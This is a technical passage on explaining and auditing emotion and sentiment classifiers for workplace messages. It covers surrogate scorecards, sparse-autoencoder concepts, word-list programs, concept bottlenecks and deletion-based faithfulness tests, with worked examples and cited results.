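In *J-Miner* (August 2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues fitted their rules to the classifier's labels and measured fidelity directly. Their main classifiers are versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, fine-tuned separately for each task. In the Sentiment task, the classifier labels tweets positive or negative.

J-Miner gets readable names from the model's own vocabulary. At each layer, the model holds a *hidden state* for every word of the message, which is a long list of numbers. A technique called J-Lens converts a hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary:

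$$r = U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, h)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at layer ℓ. The matrix *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> describes how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Norm and *U* are the model's usual final steps for turning a state into scores for possible next words. The highest-scoring words are therefore roughly the ones this state would make the model more likely to write.

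The program builds the rule as follows:

1. Record the three highest-scoring names at each position in the message, from layer 14 to layer 23.
2. Drop names that would give the answer away, such as "positive" and "negative".
3. Treat every remaining name as a yes-or-no variable, which is "active" if the name came up anywhere in the message.
4. Drop variables that are active in fewer than 3% of messages, and keep the 16 whose frequency differs most between the classifier's two labels.
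5. Fit a weight for each variable, so that the total predicts the classifier's label.

The result is a scorecard:

$$z = b + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_{16}c_{16}$$

Each *c* is 1 if the variable is active and 0 if it isn't, each *w* is a weight, and *b* is the starting score. The scorecard predicts "positive" when *z* is above zero. For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables *amazing*, *bad* and *worse* were active. *Amazing* counted towards positive, while *bad* and *worse* counted more heavily towards negative. The total was −2.255, which matches the classifier's negative label. Neither "amazing" nor "worse" appears in the tweet. J-Lens had read *amazing* at the word "soooo".

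For comparison, Gao and colleagues built a second scorecard in the same way from 16 words that appear in the messages. The table shows how often each scorecard matched the classifier's label on new examples.

| Task | Always the commonest label | 16 literal words | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
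| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity of online comments | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

On the tweets, using literal words gives only six percentage points more fidelity (agreement with the classifier) than always choosing the most common label, while using the internal variables gives 28 points more. A more compact rule, with at most five conditions joined by "and" and "or", still reached 81.8% fidelity. The tweet scorecard matched the human labels 80.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the classifier.

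The literal-word result counts against simple keyword explanations, but other rules about text could do better. The baseline uses single words, so it can't represent "still waiting" as a phrase or group several ways of chasing a reply, as Ramon and colleagues did. It also has only 16 entries, whereas a commercial keyword layer might have thousands. Keywords did well on spam, where the vocabulary is formulaic, and the internal scorecard did worst on sarcasm.

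Results also vary between classifiers. When Gao and colleagues repeated the tweet task with five other language models, fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 87.5% for the internal scorecards and from 62.8% to 66.0% for the literal-word scorecards.

None of the tasks used workplace messages. The tweet task has no neutral label, and its test set has equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, so the 84.3% can't be applied to an office where most messages are neutral.

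### The classifier's mistakes

When a classifier is usually right, any rule that is good at the task will usually agree with it, whether or not the rule reflects how the classifier works. Agreement on the classifier's mistakes is better evidence that it does, because a rule that merely solves the task well would tend to give the correct label.

The classifiers mislabeled 281 test examples across the six tasks. The internal scorecards gave the same wrong label in 66.2% of these cases, and the literal-word scorecards did so in 50.9%. Random guessing between the two possible labels would match about half the time, so the literal-word scorecards are almost no help in explaining why the classifiers go wrong.

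As a control, Gao and colleagues kept the same internal variables but refitted the weights to the human labels. The scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the classifier's 281 mistakes, only seven fewer than when the weights were fitted to the classifier's own labels. Most of the advantage over literal words must therefore come from the variables. Some of the "mistakes" may also be ambiguous texts or texts with doubtful human labels, which a sensible rule could label the same way as the classifier without copying it.

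On the tweets, the scorecard reproduced 39 of the classifier's 57 mistakes. In the other 18 cases it gave the opposite label, so it couldn't explain the classifier's label. Calculated from the published figures, the scorecard's fidelity was about 86% where the classifier was right and 68% where it was wrong. That lower fidelity is a drawback in a workplace product, since employees are most likely to ask for a reason when the label is wrong.

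### Deleting words and switching off concepts

A rule can predict the label well even if the things it refers to don't affect the label. To check for this, Gao and colleagues found the active variable that contributed most to each message's score and deleted the words where J-Lens had read it. If the variable counted towards "positive", deleting those words should move the classifier's output towards "negative". They compared the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random words.

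Targeted deletion moved the classifier's output in the predicted direction more often than random deletion did on all six tasks, by an average of 12.45 percentage points. In one toxic comment, J-Lens had associated "dark" and "shameless" with *hate*. Deleting those two words changed the classifier's label to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

The results were weaker for tweets. Deleting the words behind the scorecard's main reason moved the output in the predicted direction 55.6% of the time, compared with 46.8% for random words. The test counts any movement in the right direction, however small, and covers only the 401 of 600 tweets that met its conditions, such as losing fewer than half their words. Deleting a word can change several variables at once, so Gao and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of any single variable.

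Researchers can avoid that last problem by changing the model's internal state instead of the message. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, using a method called ClassifSAE. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a list of features and then rebuilds the state from that list. Most of the features are zero for any one message. The researchers trained this network together with a simple classifier that had to reproduce the original model's labels from a small subset of the features. They kept 20 such features, which they call concepts.

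They tested seven language models on four datasets, including film reviews and tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. When they replaced the hidden state with the version rebuilt from the concepts, the model kept its label for about 96–98% of texts, averaged over the datasets. The concepts therefore preserve nearly everything the label depends on at that layer. Switching off one active concept changed the label in about 10–18% of cases. A low figure doesn't prove that a concept is irrelevant, because others may support the same label. If a screen showed only one concept, the concepts it left out would often be enough to produce the label.

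Another method, HI-Concept, trains its concepts to have a large effect. Switching one off changed the label in up to 34% of cases, depending on the model. However, each concept was active on roughly 40–60% of texts, compared with about 10% for ClassifSAE, and the texts that shared a concept had less in common. An employee learns very little from a reason that applies to half of all messages. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't yet fully reconcile causal effect with interpretability.

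Their measure of interpretability has a weakness when applied to emotion labels. It uses a separate language model to check whether the texts that activate a concept are similar to one another. A concept that responds to messages about invoices might well score higher than one that responds to impatience, because impatient messages can be about anything.

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which produces rules, unlike ClassifSAE and HI-Concept. It finds single internal values whose replacement with an average value changes the model's behaviour, then learns a readable rule for the inputs on which this happens. The researchers found 1,749 such values and obtained rules that held up well on new examples for 399 of them. The main experiments were on arithmetic and on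 prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

For a sentiment classifier, the same approach could support a statement such as "without this internal value, messages asking about a late reply lose their negative label". That would be stronger evidence than fidelity, but nobody knows yet how many such values a sentiment classifier has. Sovrano and colleagues also caution that switching off a value can show that it is necessary, but not that it is sufficient or that their rule is the only one that fits.

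### Better fidelity from less accurate reasons

J-Miner's scorecard requires the classifier's hidden states, which makes it inconvenient to run in a product. Gao and colleagues so trained a much smaller language model, called the text reader, to predict the 16 variables directly from the message. They kept the scorecard and its weights the same. They trained one reader only to predict the variables and another to also match the classifier's label probabilities.

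| Source of the 16 variables | Fidelity to the classifier | Accuracy of the variables (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own hidden states | 88.8% | exact by definition |
| Reader trained on the variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader trained on the variables and the label probabilities | 93.3% | 0.655 |

These are averages over the six tasks. Fidelity rises with each row, while the variables become less accurate. The second reader got an average of 4.2 of the 16 variables wrong per message, but its errors tended to move the score towards the classifier's label. When its variables changed the score, they moved it in that direction 91% of the time.

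For example, in the tweet about *Twilight*, the first reader missed *amazing* and added seven negative variables that hadn't been active in the classifier. The score fell from −2.255 to −8.782, but the label stayed negative, so a fidelity check would count the result as a success. An employee would see a longer and more one-sided list of reasons.

This is unusually direct evidence that fidelity can't substitute for faithfulness, because the classifier's own variables were available for comparison. Most suppliers don't provide these variables with their explanations. If a supplier reports that its rules match the classifier 93% of the time, an auditor should ask where the rules' inputs come from and whether anyone has compared them with the classifier's internal states.

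### What the variable names mean

The variable names on J-Miner's scorecard rarely match words in the message, even though they look like keywords. On average, only 9.8% of activations occurred in a message containing the variable's name, and only 4.1% did for the tweets. When Gao and colleagues refitted the tweet scorecard using only these literal matches, its fidelity fell to 49.3%, below the 56.2% for always giving the most common label. When they used only the other activations, fidelity stayed at 84.3%.

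A variable's name can be meaningful even when it differs from the word where the variable is active. If *bad* is active at the word "awful", most people would accept the name as a summary. *Hate* at "shameless" is harder to defend, and *amazing* at "soooo" in a complaint is misleading unless the reader knows that other variables outweighed it. Some of the useful information is at positions without letters or digits, such as punctuation marks. Ignoring everything J-Lens read at those positions lowered the tweet scorecard's fidelity from 84.3% to 80.5%.

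Gao and colleagues state that a name identifies an event in their measuring procedure and doesn't carry its ordinary meaning. "Not *bad*" in one of their rules means that the procedure didn't detect *bad*, not that the message is fairly good.

The rules' accuracy doesn't depend on readable names either. The researchers repeated the procedure with a simpler way of converting hidden states into vocabulary. The new scorecard's fidelity on the tweets was slightly higher, at 86.2%, but only six of its 16 variables had complete English words as names. Across four tasks, the names that weren't complete English words were in other scripts, such as Arabic and Chinese, or were fragments such as "pekt". A sparse autoencoder gave 81.7% fidelity on the tweets, using features that had no names until someone studied the messages that activated them.

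Developers face a difficult choice because, in these tests, the rules that tracked the classifier best used variables whose names don't have their ordinary meanings, while rules about the actual words were easy to understand but tracked it poorly. Suppose the classifier labels the reminder about the numbers negative, and the variable *angry* is active at "twice". The explanation "flagged because it says 'angry'" would be false, and "flagged because the sender is angry" would be a worse explanation.

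A developer could instead use the internal rule to choose which words to test, in this case "twice". If deleting "twice" changes the label, and deleting other single words usually doesn't, the developer can tell the employee on the screen that the label depended on "twice", without mentioning *angry*. If the label stays the same, the developer has learned something about the classifier's internal states but doesn't yet have an explanation to show the employee.

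## Classifiers that reach their label by rules

The rules in the last two sections describe classifiers that would produce the same labels without them. A team can instead use rules to compute the label. The explanation is then a record of the calculation, so it is faithful by construction. The team still has to check whether the rules give correct interpretations of messages, and how much of the interpretation comes from the rules.

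### Word lists that show their working

SentiStrength, a word-list program built for short informal texts, can print the calculation behind each label. *Sentiment Polarity Detection for Software Development* (Calefato, Lanubile and colleagues, 2017) reproduces its output for "Thank you, that was really helpful". "Thank" scores +2, and "helpful" scores +2, which "really" raises to +3. The program adds the strongest positive score in the message to the strongest negative score. A score of +1 or −1 means no sentiment. This message has no negative sentiment, so the sum is 3 − 1 = 2 and the label is positive.

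To trace the reminder about the numbers, suppose "thanks" scores +2 like "thank", and "waiting" has the invented score of −2 used earlier.

| Message | Positive | Negative | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Still waiting on the numbers I asked for twice. Thanks in advance" | +2 | −2 | Neutral |
| The same without "twice" | +2 | −2 | Neutral |
| The same without "Thanks in advance" | +1 | −2 | Negative |
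| "Still really waiting on the numbers I asked for twice. Thanks in advance" | +2 | −3 | Negative |
| "I'm not waiting on the numbers any longer. Thanks in advance" | +2 | −1 | Positive |

The last message, an ultimatum, is labelled positive because of the negation rule. *Exploiting the Unique Expression for Improved Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2021) explains that SentiStrength multiplies a word's score by −0.5 when a negation comes directly before it. "Waiting" therefore changes from −2 to +1, which counts as no sentiment, so "thanks" determines the label. The same rule made "not to worry, it was a permissions issue with the file" positive. SESSION, the paper's tool, cancels a negated word's score instead of reversing it. This corrects the "not to worry" sentence but wouldn't by itself change the ultimatum's label.

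An explanation that names only one word can still mislead. In "I have very simple and stupid trouble", another of Calefato and colleagues' examples, "stupid" scores −3 and "trouble" −2. The program uses only the −3, so "negative because it says 'stupid'" correctly reports where the score came from. But without "stupid", the message would still be negative because of "trouble". A product that shows one word should first rerun the program without that word to see whether the label changes. This takes a fraction of a second.

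### Correcting the list

Because the rules are explicit, developers can see exactly why a label is wrong and change the rule that caused it. Islam and Zibran (2018), in *SentiStrength-SE*, compared SentiStrength with human labels on 392 Jira comments and found 151 mismatches. They counted 205 causes, of which 123 were words with a different meaning in software, such as "error", "default" and "support". In another case, SentiStrength ended a sentence at the dot before the "x" in the version number "1.4.x" and treated the lone "x" as a kiss.

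Their corrected version, SentiStrength-SE, has a dictionary made for software teams. They took the 716 words that appeared both in SentiStrength's dictionary and in 490,000 notes developers had written about code changes. Three graduate students with programming experience marked the words they judged neutral in this setting, and the researchers removed the 216 that at least two students had marked. Some removed words still count in certain contexts, such as "fault" after "my". A negation can now affect a sentiment word with up to five words between them, and "would" or "could" cancels a sentiment word that follows.

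On 4,000 other Jira comments, the negative label's precision rose from 48% to 69%, and its recall fell from 78% to 71%. An employer could adapt a list to its own jargon in the same way, and the explanations would stay exact after every edit.

Editing the word list does little for complaints that contain no sentiment words. Islam and Zibran quote a comment that three people labelled negative although none of its words carries sentiment, and SentiStrength classified it as neutral. A developer could add "asked for twice" to the list, but the next impatient colleague may write "third time of asking". Adding more labels doesn't solve this either. *DEVA* (Islam and Zibran, 2018) labels developers' comments with states including stress and depression, but it too depends on what its dictionaries contain.

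Rules that anyone can read may also contain faults that nobody has noticed. One is visible in Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the copy of the VADER word list in a widely used Python toolkit. VADER looks for negations up to three words before a scored word and multiplies the score by −0.74 if it finds one. If the message contains "but", it halves the scores before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. It then converts the total *s* to a number between −1 and 1:

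$$\text{compound}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+15}}$$

VADER's *Python Code Example* lists a result of 0.4404 for "The book was good", which means "good" scores 1.9 before conversion. By these rules, "The draft is good but the numbers are not good" should get 0.95 − 2.11 = −1.16, or −0.29 after conversion, but the program gives it 0.70 if no other word in the sentence has a score. When a word occurs twice, the code uses the position of the first occurrence for both, so it misses the "not" before the second "good". An explanation that showed two positive scores for "good" would be faithful and would make the fault obvious.

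### A learned parser and fixed rules

*Faithful by Definition* (Xing and Cambria, 2026) keeps the explicit rules but applies them to a description of the message instead of its words. Xing and Cambria trained a language model, called the parser, to turn the text into a short script with twelve slots. Each slot holds a particular type of statement, written in a small fixed vocabulary. A fixed list of rules then computes the emotion from the script alone.

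The vocabulary comes from Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a linguistic theory that defines complicated concepts using a few basic words. Wierzbicka argued in *Defining emotion concepts* (1992) that words such as GOOD, BAD, WANT and HAPPEN are enough to define anger or sadness as a short scenario of thoughts, wants and feelings. Xing and Cambria transcribed their rules from published definitions of this kind. Vanhatalo, Tissari and colleagues found in *Something bad can now happen to me here* (2019) that native Finnish speakers generally matched such definitions to the expected emotion words, which is some evidence that ordinary speakers recognise them.

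An invented script for the reminder might contain these lines:

- I wanted someone to do something.
- I said this to this someone two times.
- This someone did not do it.
- I feel something bad because of this.

For example, a rule might assign the label anger whenever someone did not do what the writer wanted and the writer feels bad about it. Anyone who reads the rule can see that deleting the fourth line would remove the label, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. No method in the previous sections offers as strong a guarantee.

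However, the guarantee covers only the steps from the script to the label. The reminder doesn't mention a bad feeling, so the parser had to infer the fourth line. If it writes that line for every late request, the rules will label calm colleagues angry even when applied correctly. The parser is also a neural network, so explaining why it wrote the line poses the same difficulty as explaining why an ordinary classifier chose "angry". Xing and Cambria acknowledge that all the empirical risk lies in the parser.

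The design does make the parser's mistakes easier to find, because a reviewer can check whether the message supports each line. An employee could do the same, and "I never said I felt bad" is a more precise objection than "I wasn't angry". Xing and Cambria have released a dataset, EmoExpl-1200, that includes such line-by-line checks.

Their parser had an accuracy of 0.33 and a selective accuracy of 0.48 on a small test set of event descriptions. Selective accuracy normally means accuracy on only the cases a system chooses to answer. For example, a system that answers 69 of 100 messages and gets 33 right has a selective accuracy of 33/69, or 0.48. Its accuracy over all 100 is 0.33 if each missing answer counts as an error. Selective accuracy is hard to interpret without the share of messages answered, because a system can often raise it by answering fewer.

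Xing and Cambria report no significant difference in accuracy from a black-box model, whose reasoning users can't inspect. Because the test set was small, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. With 100 texts, for example, an accuracy of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.43, so the test could miss a substantial difference. The texts were also first-person descriptions of events, which usually explain what happened more fully than office messages do. At this accuracy, the system is a promising research design, but employers shouldn't use it to flag individuals.

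A prompt that lists rules can look like a rule-based classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules determine the label. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), an automated process rewrote a prompt for labelling emotions in the GoEmotions comments. The original prompt asked for every emotion that clearly applied, and the model kept adding unnecessary labels. The new prompt has rules "in strict priority order", including one for emotions that writers explicitly attribute to themselves. The paper calls this structure algorithmic, but a language model still decides whether each rule applies and may not follow the order. If the model says it chose a label under Rule B, that explanation needs testing like any other reason a model gives.

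### Readable features between the message and the label

Other designs let a neural network read the message but base the decision on a set of features that people can inspect. The best known are concept bottlenecks. A developer chooses concepts such as "repeats an earlier request", "mentions a missed deadline" and "thanks the reader", and trains a network to detect them, using messages that people have labelled for each concept. A simple rule then computes the final label from the detected concepts alone. Only the rule is transparent, but the team can measure each detector's precision separately. If an employee shows that the network got a concept wrong, the team can correct it and recompute the label.

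Lin and Morency (2023), in *SENTECON*, avoid the work of labelling concepts by borrowing the categories of an existing word list. One of their lists is LIWC, which psychologists use to sort words into categories, 52 of which concern topics rather than grammar. SenteCon works as follows:

1. Turn every word in a category into an embedding with a language model called MPNet.
2. Average the embeddings to get one point that represents the category.
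3. Turn the new message into an embedding and measure its similarity to each category's point.
4. Multiply each similarity by a learned weight and add up the results to choose the label.

A variant called SenteCon+ replaces the words in step 1 with whole sentences containing them, taken from the kind of text the classifier will handle. In both versions, anyone can read the weights in step 4 and calculate how much each category contributed. The similarities come from MPNet, and they are connected to the category names only because MPNet placed the message near certain words.

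To check the names, Lin and Morency had six people rate how strongly each of 100 lines from the television series *Friends* expressed each category. The table compares each LIWC version's accuracy with how well its category scores fit these ratings.

| Classifier | Emotion in *Friends* dialogue | Sentiment in film reviews | Fit between category scores and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 48.1% | 49.9% | – |
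| Word counts in each category | 46.5% | 67.8% | Baseline |
| SenteCon+ with the general MPNet | 54.6% | 88.0% | Better than word counts |
| SenteCon+ with MPNet fine-tuned for the task | 59.9% | 93.2% | Worse than word counts |
| Fine-tuned MPNet without categories | 59.8% | 93.4% | – |

Fine-tuning removes almost all of the accuracy loss, but the category scores then match their names less well than simple word counts do. The scores must contain information that the names don't describe. Gao and colleagues' text reader had the same problem, since training it to match the classifier's label made its named variables less accurate. An explanation such as "negative because of a high *anger* score" would describe step 4 correctly, but readers would take "anger" to mean more than it does. Lin and Morency recommend the general MPNet where agreement with people matters most. A developer of a concept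 bottleneck can also limit the problem by having detectors pass on only "yes" or "no", since a graded score leaves more room for hidden information.

Fuzzy fingerprints take transparency of the final step even further, but give up readable names. Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho (2026), in *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, fine-tune RoBERTa to recognise emotions and then remove its final layer. RoBERTa summarises each message, along with the conversation before it, as a list of 768 or 1,024 numbers. For each emotion, the program adds up these lists over all training examples and keeps the *k* positions with the highest totals. The position ranked *i* gets the weight

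$$\mu_i = 1-0.8\times\frac{i-1}{k}$$

The resulting set of weighted positions is the emotion's fingerprint. A new message gets a fingerprint in the same way. To compare the two fingerprints, the program takes the smaller of the two weights at each position they share, adds these up and divides the sum by *k*. It labels the message with the emotion that has the highest result.

One of their examples is very close to the running message: "You still have not given me those files I've asked you for." With *k* = 7, it shares three positions with the fingerprint for anger.

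| Position | Weight in the message | Weight in anger | Smaller weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 679 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 292 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The similarity to anger is 2.43 / 7 = 0.35, and the similarity to every other emotion is zero. "Don't forget to give me the files I've asked you for" scores 0.44 for neutral and zero for the rest. The dataset's human label for the first message was also neutral, though Pereira and colleagues reasonably argue that anger could be right.

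The calculation is exact and anyone can repeat it by hand, but an employee would learn nothing from "angry because positions 8, 679 and 292 were active". Pereira and colleagues say that the positions have no explicit meaning. Seven positions are also far too few for an accurate classifier. On DailyDialog, a collection of conversations written for English learners, macro F1 was 17 with five positions and 20 with ten. It peaked at 51.9 with 300, compared with 51.2 for the ordinary RoBERTa classifier. An explanation from a classifier that accurate would have to list up to 300 numbered positions.

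Fingerprints are more useful to developers, who can see which emotions have overlapping fingerprints and inspect close decisions. Using fingerprints also made the classifier slightly less likely to label emotional messages as neutral. The two versions disagreed on 69 messages, and the combined judgement of three experts favoured the fingerprint label on 59% of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

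### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building the explanation into the model in a 2019 paper that Lin and Morency cite. She urged developers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argued that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly where the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of previous offences.

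Her first point applies fully to workplace messages. A manager who acts on a flag needs the reason for that flag, and an explanation that is right for most messages may be wrong for the flagged one. The claim about accuracy is harder to apply, because messages don't come as meaningful features. A system first has to detect that "asked for twice" is a complaint, and a word list does this badly.

In Lin and Morency's results, rules that could only count words were about 26 percentage points less accurate on film reviews than the fine-tuned language model. The loss was small only where a neural network did most of the processing before the transparent part, as in SenteCon and fuzzy fingerprints, which lost almost no accuracy. Larger models may have widened the gap for implied emotion, since GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the small trained classifiers in Bommana and colleagues' 2026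 test on scenes without emotion words. On the German developer posts, however, a word list was twice as accurate as one of the language models, so an employer needs to compare both on its own sample.

A word list works well when the employer can write down what it wants to catch, such as insults or explicit complaints, and when a flag can affect a particular person. An employee can check the whole calculation, and the employer can correct a bad rule for everyone at once. A word list works poorly for implied frustration, because most of the evidence is in phrases that nobody thought to list.

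For implied frustration, a concept bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts is the more practical option if the team can have people label several hundred messages for each concept. The team should then score each concept detector separately and tell employees that software inferred the concepts. Otherwise, the team can keep the word list and leave a message unlabelled when it contains no listed phrase. The reminder about the numbers and many other polite complaints would then probably go unlabelled.

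## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An employer that wants to catch implied frustration will probably use a neural network and a separate way to explain its output, such as a rule layer, a surrogate, an attribution method or a language model. Someone then has to check the explanations against the classifier. The easiest checks count labels in an archive of messages, but changing the messages and running the classifier again is more informative.

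In an invented audit, a company's classifier flags 150 of 1,000 chat messages as frustrated. The product's keyword rule layer supplies the reasons, such as "flagged because it contains 'still waiting'". The layer normally runs only on flagged messages, but the auditor runs it on all 1,000. The layer finds at least one of its phrases in 130 messages, 90 of which the classifier flagged.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier doesn't flag | Total |
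|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer finds a phrase | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Rule layer finds nothing | 60 | 810 | 870 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

### Agreement corrected for the base rate

The rule layer and the classifier agree on 900 of the 1,000 messages, including 90 that both label as frustrated and 810 that neither does. This 90% agreement is only five percentage points higher than a program would achieve by always answering "not frustrated".

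Cohen's kappa, a close relative of the Fleiss' kappa used for human labellers, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the rule layer and the classifier each flagged as many messages as they do now, but independently of each other. Both would flag a given message with probability 0.13 × 0.15 = 0.0195, and neither would with probability 0.87 × 0.85 = 0.7395, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is the sum, 0.759. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759), or about 0.59. The program that always answers "not frustrated" has a kappa of 0.

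Kappa values from different channels aren't directly comparable. Suppose the same rule layer runs in a calmer channel, where the classifier flags only 20 messages in 1,000. If the layer still finds a phrase in 60% of the flagged messages and 4.7% of the others, agreement rises to about 95%, but kappa falls to about 0.29. An auditor who reports kappa should also report the four counts used to calculate it.

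A kappa of 0.59 supports the claim that the rules agree with the classifier well beyond chance, but it is no evidence of why the classifier flagged any message.

### Coverage and rule precision

The rule layer provides a reason for 90 of the 150 flagged messages, a coverage of 60%. For the other 60, the product has to leave the reason blank or get it from somewhere else. Rule precision is 90 out of 130, or 69%.

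By these counts, the classifier flags 69% of messages with a listed phrase and 7% of messages without one. But an average over phrases can hide a bad rule. Suppose the classifier flags 50 of the 55 messages that contain "still waiting", 30 of the 35 with "second reminder" and 10 of the 40 with "any update". The screen can then give "any update" as the reason for a flag even though the classifier does not flag three quarters of the messages that contain it.

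### Agreement on the classifier's mistakes

As in the J-Miner tests, agreement on the classifier's mistakes is better evidence than overall agreement. Checking this requires human labels, so suppose the auditor has colleagues label the same 1,000 messages and they find 80 mistakes (50 false flags and 30 missed complaints).

| | Messages | Rule layer gives the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | 920 | 875 (95%) |
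| False flags | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Missed complaints | 30 | 10 (33%) |

When the classifier is wrong, the rule layer usually matches the colleagues' labels. Across all 1,000 messages, it matches those labels 930 times and the classifier's labels 900 times. The rules describe what people in the company call frustration better than they describe what the classifier flags, which is unsurprising because people wrote them. This might be a reason to replace the classifier with the rules, but they explain its false flags poorly, giving no reason for 35 of the 50.

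With only 80 mistakes, the true rate of agreement on mistakes could be from about 22% to 42%. Even 42% is low enough for the auditor to say that the rules don't account for the classifier's mistakes.

### Deleting the named words

Counts can't show whether the listed phrases affect the label. The auditor can find out by deleting them.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, call the resulting drop in the classifier's output *comprehensiveness*:

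$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

Here *m*(*x*)<sub>j</sub> is the probability the classifier *m* gives to its predicted label *j* for the message *x*, and *x* ∖ *r* is the message without the named words *r*. In the earlier reminder example, "still waiting" has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and "asked for twice" has 0.40. A negative score would mean that removing the words named as the reason raised the probability of the predicted label.

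The drop needs to be compared with the drop from a random ranking, because deleting any words can change the output. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues deleted between 1% and 50% of the words in order of importance and averaged the drops. The average was 0.187 for LIME's ranking, 0.129 for a ranking by attention (the weight a network gives each word when it combines them), and 0.058 for a random ranking. But attention agreed better with the words people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.417, compared with 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for the random ranking. Someone who judged the highlights by eye would therefore have preferred attention's to LIME's, even though attention did worse on the deletion test.

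In the invented audit, the auditor deletes the named phrases from the 90 messages that contain them, and the flag disappears in 36. Deleting the same number of random words from each message removes the flag in 9. The auditor has shown that the classifier needed the named phrases in 36 of the 150 flagged messages, or 24%. A more cautious estimate is 18%, since the result for random words suggests that about 9 of those 36 flags would have disappeared whichever words the auditor deleted.

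The auditor can say that the classifier would not have flagged a message in this group without those words, but the product implies this about all 90 messages.

### The number of words matters

The random control must delete as many words as the explanation highlights, because comprehensiveness naturally rises with the share of words removed, as *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* notes. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) gives the extreme case of an explanation that highlights the entire text. It scores well because nothing remains after deletion, but it is uninformative. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also uses random deletions matched in number as a control for explanations of video.

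Newer measures can have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Some delete words at random, using each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping or removing it. A method that gives ten words an average score of 0.6 will select about six of them, while one with an average of 0.3 will select about three, even if both rank the words identically. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) removes the advantage this difference creates by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that the averages match. A power of one half, for example, turns 0.25 into 0.5 and 0.81 into 0.9.

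One study compared attribution methods on two open language models, Llama and Mistral. The study's own method did well on a corrected version of comprehensiveness, a test that removes the important words, but no method was consistently best on the test that keeps them. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the study's program still replaces removed words with zeros, so the altered input is no more natural than before.

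### When deletion misses a real cause

The classifier still flagged 54 of the 90 messages after the named words were deleted, but those words may still have contributed to the original flags. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains why with a standard example from philosophy. Two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so removing one cause at a time would make both look irrelevant.

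Complaints often express frustration more than once, so deleting one phrase at a time may barely change the score. Suppose "Still waiting on the numbers, and this is the third time I've asked" has a frustration score of 0.92. Deleting only "still waiting" lowers the score to 0.88, and deleting only "this is the third time I've asked" lowers it to 0.90, but deleting both lowers it to 0.15.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) used 1,000 short requests to a digital assistant to study models that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One model gave a 99.99% probability that a request for notifications about calendar events belonged under setting a calendar entry, and deleting any single word left that decision unchanged. The same model gave a 99.7% probability to its label for a question about the time difference between California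 and New York, but one word accounted for nearly all of that probability. An auditor therefore can't tell from high confidence whether a label depends on one word or on several that could replace each other.

Deleting words in combination can reveal when a message repeats the same cue. Brom and Weigang divided each text into at most eight pieces, so testing every combination took no more than 256 versions and cost about $0.0006 per decision with a commercial model. To check whether such tests detect repetition, they trained a model on requests with two invented words, either of which was enough to produce a certain label. A variant of Shapley values that scores pairs of words identified the repetition with a macro F1 of 0.90. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes another method, recalculating the importance of the remaining words after each removal.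 For example, after "still waiting" is removed, a faithful method should rank "third time" as important.

Repetition also limits the score that a perfect explanation can get. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a toy classifier that adds 0.7 to its output if either of two features is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. Deleting the four features one at a time in the best order lowers the output by a total of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and then 1.0, an average of 0.6. If the classifier instead needs both features in each pair, the first deletion can lower the output by 0.7, and the best average is 0.925.

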